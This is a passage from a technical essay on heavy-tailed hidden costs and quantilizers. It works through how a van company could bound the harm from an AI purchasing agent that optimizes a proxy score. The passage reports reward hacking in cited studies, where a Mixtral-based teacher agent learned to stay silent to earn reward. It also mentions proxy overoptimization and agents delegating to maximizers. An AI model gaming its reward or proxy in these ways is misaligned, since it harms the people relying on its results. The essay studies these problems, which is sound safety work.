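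The tail must also be heavy enough. Nordhaus looked for evidence of this in data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He fitted a power law to falls in output per person over ten-year periods and found a tail index α of about 4.2. He calculates that with an index of 3, the theorem would require an η of at least 4. The threshold for η should be 3, because his condition uses the exponent of the density, while the fitted index describes the tail probability. Both thresholds are above the usual η of 2.

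This evidence is weaker for the worst disasters. For falls of more than 70%, the index drops to 2.36 with an error of 0.75, and Nordhaus notes that this error is an underestimate because the periods overlap. At that index, an η of 2 is close to the threshold. The most extreme points all come from Liberia, and the data include no global collapse of the kind the theorem is about.

The two economists also disagreed about how to combine studies. Weitzman averaged the upper 5% levels from 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and got 7°C. Nordhaus objected that if the studies use partly independent data, combining the data would give a narrower range. Weitzman had replied to the earlier paper in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), saying that most climate scientists see the studies as different models, not as repeated measurements within one model.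 The van company has the same problem with the values of ξ it borrowed from hurricanes, banks and cyberattacks. These values don't measure the same quantity, so averaging them would not bring the company closer to its agent's ξ.

Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, caps the value of an extra unit of consumption. The average of that value is then finite even if the tail is heavy, and a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy one. The two distributions from the first section show how. If every cost above 2 counts as the same total disaster, the exponential has a 14% chance of disaster and the Pareto has a 6% chance. If disaster begins at 20, the Pareto is about 300,000 times more likely to cause one. Choosing a policy therefore requires knowing where additional harm stops mattering, as well as whether the tail is heavy.

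Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. A cap, a truncated distribution or a prior that nearly rules out large spreads removes the infinity, but the finite answer can still be very large and can depend on the cap or prior the analyst chose. The critics have therefore not shown that the answer is robust.

The average loss depends less on the cap when there is more data. Suppose the company has ten lognormal losses with a median of $10 and a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. If this spread were known exactly, the average loss would be $16.50. With the Student t prediction, it is about $22 if losses stop at $10 million, $37 if they stop at $10 billion and $750 if they stop at $10 trillion. With 100 losses, the average stays near $17 for any cap below about 10¹⁵⁰ times the median, which no real harm could approach. So if the lognormal curve is right, a moderate record makes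 the infinite average without a cap irrelevant in practice. The larger danger is that the curve is wrong for losses larger than those recorded, and 100 ordinary losses do little to rule that out.

### When the prior decides the tail

Suppose the company believes that harms above $10,000 follow a Pareto tail with ξ = 0.5, but allows some chance that ξ is 1.39. As in the earlier table of limits on harm, one order in 1,000 causes more than $10,000 of harm. The table shows how much these orders add to the average hidden cost per order.

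| Limit on harm | 1% chance that ξ is 1.39 | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $23 | $46 |
| $10 billion | $37 | $190 |
| $100 trillion | $250 | $2,300 |

Two reasonable analysts could choose 1% and 10%. By Bayes' rule, new data multiply both analysts' odds by the same factor, so the odds still differ 11-fold afterwards. If ξ really is 0.5, enough data on large losses will eventually make both probabilities negligible, but only if one value of ξ applies to the whole tail. If the tail might become heavier above $10 million, and no recorded loss has come near that level, the analysts will still disagree almost as much as they did before seeing the data.

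An average calculated this way rests partly on measurement and partly on belief, and the company should report the two parts separately. The company can use the records to estimate the median harm, the frequency of moderately large harms and perhaps the chance of a new type of incident. The rest depends on the prior and the cap, so the company should state both next to the result and explain why it chose them. If it reports only a single figure such as $37, readers can't see that a different but defensible choice would have given $2,300.

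The company can still find out whether the choice matters for a particular decision. Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events included. A planner might first ignore earthquakes that happen less than once in 100 years and conclude that houses should stand 100 metres from a fault. If adding the 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes barely changes that distance, the tail matters little to the decision. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the analysis can't give a best distance until somebody decides which earthquakes are too rare to include.

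Nordhaus adds that a decision can be stable even when the expected loss is not. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, they don't affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss. Likewise, a flaw in the banking system that would cost the van company the same whether a person or an agent places the order doesn't affect the choice between them. But a harm that only the agent could cause is relevant to that choice, and past orders by human buyers contain no information about how large it could be.

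## Choosing how strongly to optimize

Once the van company has estimated the tail of hidden cost under its base distribution, it can use the estimate to choose q. If it knows only the average cost k, it must allow for a hidden cost of up to k/q, because all the harm might fall on the orders the agent favours. The shape of the tail limits how much harm can fall on those orders, so using it usually gives a figure below k/q.

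### The worst case for a known tail

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as D does. Imagine an adversary who knows every action's hidden cost and wants to push the agent's average as high as this limit allows. The adversary raises the most harmful action to 1/q times its usual probability, then the next most harmful, and so on. The new probabilities add up to 1 once the adversary has covered the worst fraction q of D. The quantilizer's average hidden cost therefore satisfies

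E_Q[C] ≤ ES_q(C),

where ES_q(C) is the expected shortfall, the average cost in the worst fraction q of cases under D. Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, prove that this is the highest average possible under the 1/q limit, for any cost with a finite mean. As *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020) notes, some distribution actually reaches the maximum. A quantilizer reaches it if the highest-scoring actions are also the most harmful. Otherwise its hidden cost, the marginal expected shortfall, is lower.

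The table gives the bound for costs that average 1 under D. The formulas for the exponential and the Pareto come from *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018).

| Hidden cost under D | Bound | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 2 | 2 − q | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Exponential | 1 + ln(1/q) | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | q^(−0.5) | 3.2 | 10 |
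| Pareto, ξ = 0.9 | q^(−0.9) | 7.9 | 63 |
| Only the mean is known | 1/q | 10 | 100 |

The bound depends on more than the mean and ξ. A generalized Pareto distribution starting at zero with a mean of 1 and ξ = 0.5 gives 5.3 and 19 instead of 3.2 and 10. The company should therefore calculate the bound from the whole fitted distribution.

The bound also holds if hidden benefits have no limit. Carey shows that only imitation has a guarantee in that case, but this result assumes that the company knows only the net average. If the company knows the distribution of C under D, including the benefits, it knows how bad the worst fraction q can be.

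When harms have several causes, the bounds for each cause can be added. Herdegen and Munari show that the expected shortfall of a sum is never more than the sum of the expected shortfalls. If the bound at q = 0.1 is $8 for counterfeit parts and $5 for stolen card details, the bound for both together is at most $13, however the two are related.

The company can also use the bound to check its fitted tail. The audit in the section on optimization found an average hidden cost of about $3 for all orders and $40 for the top 1%. A simple Pareto with a mean of $3 and ξ = 0.5 allows an average of at most $30 for any 1% of orders, so that tail can't be right unless the audit's averages are off by chance. A simple Pareto needs a ξ of at least 0.56 to allow $40.

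The next table applies the bounds to the company's earlier prices, with k = $3. It shows the average price plus the largest possible average hidden cost.

| Strategy | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | Pareto, ξ = 0.9 | Only the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $203 | $203 | $203 | $203 | $203 |
| q = 0.5 | $180 | $180 | $179 | $181 | $181 |
| q = 0.1 | $146 | $150 | $149 | $164 | $170 |
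| q = 0.01 | $126 | $137 | $150 | $309 | $420 |

If the cost is uniform or exponential, the company should choose q = 0.01. With ξ = 0.5, the two strictest options are nearly tied, and with ξ = 0.9, q = 0.01 is worse than imitating.

### A rule for q

A simple model shows how the best q depends on the tail. It is only an illustration, because real scores and costs rarely follow such neat curves. Suppose the proxy score is exponential with mean s, and the hidden cost is Pareto with mean k and a ξ between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of s(1 + ln(1/q)), so the quantilizer's guaranteed value is

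G(q) = s(1 + ln(1/q)) − k · q^(−ξ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = (ξk/s)^(1/ξ).

If s is at most ξk, the formula gives a q of 1 or more, and the company should imitate.

With s = 3 and k = 1, the best q is about 0.028 for ξ = 0.5, which guarantees a value of 7.8, and 0.26 for ξ = 0.9, which guarantees 3.7, compared with 2 for imitation. If the company knows only the mean, the best q is k/s, or a third, and the guaranteed value is 3.3, so learning that ξ is 0.9 adds only about 0.4.

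The rule changes for lighter tails. If the cost is exponential, the guaranteed value is (s − k)(1 + ln(1/q)), which keeps growing as q shrinks when s exceeds k. If the cost has an upper limit, the worst case stops growing while the score continues to rise. In both cases the company should optimize, but only among actions that D covers, because the bound does not apply to others.

The company can find the best q without assuming particular curves. The score's mean excess is the average amount by which scores in the top fraction q exceed the lowest score in that group. Shrinking q by 1% raises the average score by about 1% of this mean excess, and raises the worst-case cost by about 1% of the corresponding mean excess for cost. Shrinking q therefore improves the guarantee as long as the score has the larger mean excess. The company can read both values from mean-excess plots like the ones it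 used to check its tail fit.

For many scores, strong selection gains less than it would if the score were exponentially distributed. In a model by Yu and colleagues, the true reward is normally distributed, and no way of choosing among N answers can raise its average by more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Even choosing with a perfect score would raise the average by only 2.5 standard deviations with 100 answers and 3.9 with 10,000.

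A company that can't describe its score can set a budget for hidden cost and find the smallest q that stays within it. Norton and colleagues call this fraction the buffered probability of exceedance. If the budget is five times the average cost, the smallest q is 0.018 for an exponential distribution, 0.04 for a Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5, 0.17 for one with ξ = 0.9, and 0.2 if only the mean is known.

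*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience. Lowering q until something goes wrong would be risky. *Embedded Agency* points out that some failures appear only under strong optimization, so a good record at q = 0.1 may be weak evidence that q = 0.001 is safe.

### How errors in ξ affect q

In the earlier audit example, the estimate of ξ was 0.6 with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.9. With s = 3 and k = 1, the rule gives a q of 0.0005 at the lower end and 0.26 at the upper end, more than 500 times as large. The table shows the guaranteed value of each choice for three true values of ξ.

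| Choice | q | True ξ = 0.3 | True ξ = 0.6 | True ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume ξ = 0.3 | 0.0005 | 16.0 | −74 | −974 |
| Assume ξ = 0.6 | 0.07 | 8.8 | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| Assume ξ = 0.9 | 0.26 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Imitate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Underestimating how heavy the tail is can do far more harm than overestimating it, so the company should choose q using the upper end of the interval. In this example, that choice does better than imitation at every plausible ξ.

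Near ξ = 0.6, an error of 0.1 in ξ changes the best q by a factor of about two. To estimate the best q to within a factor of two, the company would need to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to about 1,100 excesses. If 5% of orders exceed the threshold, it would have to audit about 21,500 orders to get that many.

These calculations treat k as known, but k is hard to measure when the tail is heavy. For a Pareto with ξ = 0.9, the worst 0.1% of orders account for half of the average, so a typical record of 1,000 orders would understate k.

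### When the mean is infinite

Even imitation has no finite guarantee if ξ is 1 or more and harm has no cap. The Hill interval for ξ in the ten-loss example extended above 1, so those losses alone could not support a guarantee for any strategy.

Human buyers and an agent that imitates them perfectly have the same distribution of harm, so this is not a reason to prefer the humans. The company already bears that risk, and the relevant question is how much more it accepts by making q smaller.

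The company can still follow Chen and Wang's advice to avoid averages, because the 1/q limit also applies to probabilities:

P_Q(C > x) ≤ P_D(C > x)/q.

This holds for any ξ. With the value of ξ taken from commercial banking, one order in 27,500 did more than $1 million of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do that much harm at most once in 2,750 orders. The company can choose the smallest q that keeps this probability acceptable, but this doesn't account for how far a loss might exceed $1 million.

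### Repeated actions

As the brake pad example showed, the limit for a single order doesn't carry over to a series of orders. Harm can also build up when no parts are faulty. Suppose two suppliers are equally good, one is always a few cents cheaper, and the company's buyers choose between them at random. An agent that applies q = 0.5 to each order makes no single order more than twice as likely, but it picks the cheaper supplier every time. Fifty orders in a row from that supplier had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵ under D and are now certain. If the other supplier goes out of business, the company loses its only backup, a harm that no single order would have caused.

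For n separate choices, the limits multiply to 1/qⁿ, so with 20 orders and q = 0.1 the worst case is the average harm over the worst 1 in 10²⁰ sequences under D. This is 47 times the mean if the total harm of a sequence is exponentially distributed, and 10 billion times the mean if it is Pareto with ξ = 0.5. We could not tell from any record of orders which tail is right that far out.

To keep the limit for the whole sequence at ten, the company could apply q = 0.89 to each order, since 0.89²⁰ is about 0.1. If prices are independent and normally distributed, this saves 0.21 standard deviations per order. Ranking whole plans of 20 orders and drawing from the best tenth saves 0.39 per order with the same limit. Applying q = 0.1 to each order saves 1.75 but exceeds the limit.

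Making choices separately is safe enough if their harms add up. If the agent moves through a series of states, such as stock levels, and the harm at each step depends only on the state, the company only needs to limit how much more time the agent spends in any state than the buyers would. Linear programming can then find the best strategy. The company must still know that no important harm depends on a combination of steps.

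### When the imitator differs from the people it copies

In practice, the base distribution is often a model trained to imitate people. Such a model copies people's rare mistakes along with their ordinary behaviour. If one order in 100,000 is a disaster, a company that moves from 1,000 orders a year to a million should expect about ten disasters a year instead of one a century, even without any optimization.

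The model can also make mistakes that people never make. Suppose it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proposing an order that no buyer would place and that would do $1 million of harm. This adds $10 to its average hidden cost, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to $100. An audit of the buyers' orders would miss such an order, so the company should estimate k and ξ from the imitator's own proposed orders.

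Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this problem gets worse with stronger optimization. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that its demonstrators would never take, so it gives them some probability, and an optimizer can amplify that probability. The paper proves that once some simple event occurs for the first time, a policy can stay close to an idealized imitator and still score almost as high as possible, however safe the demonstrators are. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

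They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat and received more reward when the student's replies were more positive. They limited the agent's total Kullback–Leibler divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A quantilizer over whole conversations has a divergence of ln(1/q), so these limits correspond to a q of about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 485 million.

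The agent learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing in return, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Becoming silent used up much of the allowed divergence, but staying silent added little more. Silence was at least as common in longer chats with the same total limit, although the divergence per word was lower. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

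The experiment shows that a limit measured against an imitator can allow behaviour, in this case silence, that would be much rarer among the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who behaved this way. However, silence does little harm, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build.

They propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among those models, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. A quantilizer built on this imitator, with help requests for the leftover probability, would regain the 1/q limit relative to real people. The requests become rare over time, but nobody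 knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

The base distribution D may also include handing the job to another agent. MIRI notes that an agent seeking only a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, whereas a quantilizer avoids this if delegation is unusual in D. If the company's buyers already use bargain-hunting software, delegation isn't unusual, and the quantilizer can become an optimizer by using the software as they do.

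### Building a quantilizer

The simplest approximation is best-of-n selection from D. It makes no action more than n times as likely, so it has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Its worst-case hidden cost is the average of the largest of n costs, which is slightly lower than the quantilizer's. For exponential costs with a mean of 1, it is 2.9 for n = 10, compared with 3.3 for q = 0.1. Its average score is also lower. The method needs no training, but matching q = 0.028 takes about 36 draws per order.

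Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose choosing n with HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards to find the n at which the average true reward peaks. They also propose drawing n at random, as one plus a Poisson number with mean μ, which lets the company adjust the strength of selection smoothly. No action then becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as it was without selection.

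As n grows, the average true reward can change direction more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it never does, whatever the true reward is. Suppose the good answers are those ranked between the 50th and 90th percentiles by proxy score and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of choosing a good answer rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to 7% at n = 30 and exceeds 99% at n = 5,000. Finding one peak therefore doesn't show what happens at larger n. A sample of true rewards can also miss rare disasters, so HedgeTune doesn't replace an estimate of the tail.

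Other methods penalize unusual answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) does this by randomly rejecting some of a model's candidate answers, which avoids retraining the model.

Training an agent to quantilize directly would avoid the repeated draws, but it is harder. Carey's method of copying only the best-scoring demonstrations leaves little data when q is small. Training by trial and error needs a way to enforce the 1/q limit. When Cohen and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for departing from Mixtral, it was either too weak to restrain an agent that had found a high reward or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They had to build the limit into the agent's network, and their limit applies to an average divergence, not to each action. One could also train a second model to bet on whether an action came from the agent or from D, and penalize the agent when the bets succeed at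 odds that the 1/q limit rules out. This works only if the second model can detect rare actions.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does not expect quantilizers to be worth the lost performance, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. In the model with s = 3, k = 1 and ξ = 0.9, the best quantilizer scores 7.0 on average, while always taking the best of 1,000 actions would score 22.5. The paper describes a narrower restriction, training agents only on short-term results, with approval from an overseer. This removes the incentive to make elaborate plans to cheat the score, but an agent can order bad brake pads without such a plan.

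### Capping harm or gathering data

If a heavy tail forces the company to choose a large q, limiting the harm may be better than accepting weaker optimization. In the same model with s = 3, k = 1 and ξ = 0.9, a new control that capped the harm from any order at 20 would lower the average hidden cost from 1 to 0.5. The best moderate q would fall from 0.26 to 0.06, and the guaranteed value would nearly double, from 3.7 to 7.2.

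As q falls below 0.06, the guarantee drops to about 0.4 near q = 0.003, where most of the orders in the worst case hit the cap. After that the cost can hardly rise, so the guarantee improves as the score grows, and it passes 7.2 when q drops below about 1 in 3,200. With a low cap, strong optimization can therefore be the best choice even though the tail below the cap is heavy, provided the control limits the harm itself and not just the payment. With a cap of 100, the score alone would not exceed the cap until q fell below about 1 in 10¹⁴, so in practice such a cap would not justify optimizing.

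More data would help by narrowing the range of ξ. Suppose the company considers 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 equally likely and currently chooses q as if ξ were 0.9. Learning the true ξ would raise the guaranteed value per order by 10.5, 1.3 or 0, respectively, or about 3.9 on average. If one unit is a dollar and the company places 1,000 orders a month, the information is worth about $47,000 a year. Auditing 21,500 orders at $20 each would cost $430,000, so the audit would take about nine years to pay for itself, and the agent's model would probably change many times before then.

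For this company, a cap is the better investment if it costs less than the roughly $3.50 extra per order that it guarantees. If 100 similar companies shared the audit, each would pay $4,300 and recover it in about five weeks. This assumes that their agents and orders are alike enough for one ξ to apply to all of them.
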